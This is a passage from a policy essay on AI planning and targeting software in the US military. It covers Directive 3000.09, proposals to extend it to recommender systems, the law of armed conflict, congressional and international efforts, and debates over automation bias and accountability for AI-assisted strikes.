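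The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant bad plans among the good ones during exercises. Reviewers who reject nine out of ten bad plans are exerting some control. If they reject only two, the unit needs fewer options, more reviewers or better information.

Commanders' willingness to overrule the software also depends on how their superiors judge failures. Joey Gagnard, a columnist who favours AI planning, asks in The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* what happens to a commander who ignores the AI and then loses. Punishing that commander would teach others to follow the software blindly. So would always excusing failures that began with the software's advice.

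### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated ones. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

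The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the policy required a demanding review by senior officials, with some exemptions, but did not require a "human in the loop". The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing such weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

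Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover programs that recommend targets or rank courses of action. Under the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator who clicks on the software's top suggestion after five seconds has selected the target, just as one who studied it for an hour has.

Outdated data can affect whether a weapon hits, and when the target is a group, it can also affect how far a commander's approval extends. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for each tank separately or would need a new human decision to do so.

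On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews thereafter. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* urges the Pentagon to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs weapons. That change follows from the directive's logic, which depends on what a system does, not on whether it flies.

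CSIS's proposed wording covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS says this would include any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but Maven's recommender could help cause a death and still fall outside the wording, because a person orders the strike. A rule covering recommendations would need to state what the person must know and check before approving one.

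The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a person or software recommended it. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That last judgement depends on the circumstances of each attack, so a commander can't make it by accepting a weight that someone set in the software months before. Faster software may also make more checking feasible, because a staff that saves ten minutes on pairing can use them to look at a new picture.

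Shereshevsky argues that AI could enormously increase destruction even if better checking made every strike lawful. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or process every target. In his illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The argument is theoretical, and in Iran the supply of weapons probably limited strikes more than the supply of targets did. It is stronger for a long war with plentiful cheap bombs.

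Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered one remedy, a presumption that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. That would be easier to enforce than a general duty of restraint. But Shereshevsky acknowledges that it could encourage defenders to put soldiers among civilians. It would also give armies a reason to deny that AI had assisted a strike.

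Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report and assess. The fiscal 2024 defence authorisation act requires it to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act is more relevant to AI that advises commanders. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that under section 1533 a Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could cover a model inside a planning tool, but it does not determine how long a person must spend on a target. A 2023 bill would have required meaningful human control over nuclear launches but did not deal with conventional targeting.

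International talks have also focused on weapons. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2023 the United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reported in mid-2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree about definitions.

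According to Kahn and colleagues, the expert group's May 2025 draft included measures to detect and reduce automation bias. The broadest agreement that clearly covers advisory software is a voluntary, US-led political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits.

### Advocates, sceptics and arms-control groups

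Advocates' best argument is that keeping people in every step also leads to deaths. A tired staff can miss a safer weapon, and an enemy with more workable plans can act first. A paper from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes an "optionality advantage", in which the side with more possible courses of action is more likely to present its opponent with problems that have no good answer. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that handing technical details to software could give people more time for legal and strategic choices. But both benefits depend on commanders using the time to think rather than to process more targets.

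Sceptics in military journals doubt that this will happen by itself. An article in Military Strategy Magazine warns that armed forces are adopting language-based AI before anyone has explored how it really affects commanders' thinking. The experiments have begun to study that effect, but mostly with short tasks. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, in a Marine Corps University journal, accepts that machines will transform how forces observe, interpret and act, but argues that a person should still supervise the decision. The sceptics' strongest point is that an officer may approve a thousand machine-made plans without ever having made one, and will then be poor at recognising a bad plan. Regular exercises without the software would reduce that risk, but would take up training time.

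Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The accountability concern also applies to software that only makes recommendations. If a strike hits a school, the commander can point to the software's recommendation, the programmer can point to the commander's approval, and the analyst may never have seen the target. Each may have acted reasonably, so there may be no one who can fairly be punished or who has a strong reason to prevent the next error.

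Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. They also want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the process. With 1,000 targets a day, three stages and five minutes per review, this would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. That is more than the 20 people in the Army's Maven cell, but a small fraction of the 2,000 people the cell was said to match.
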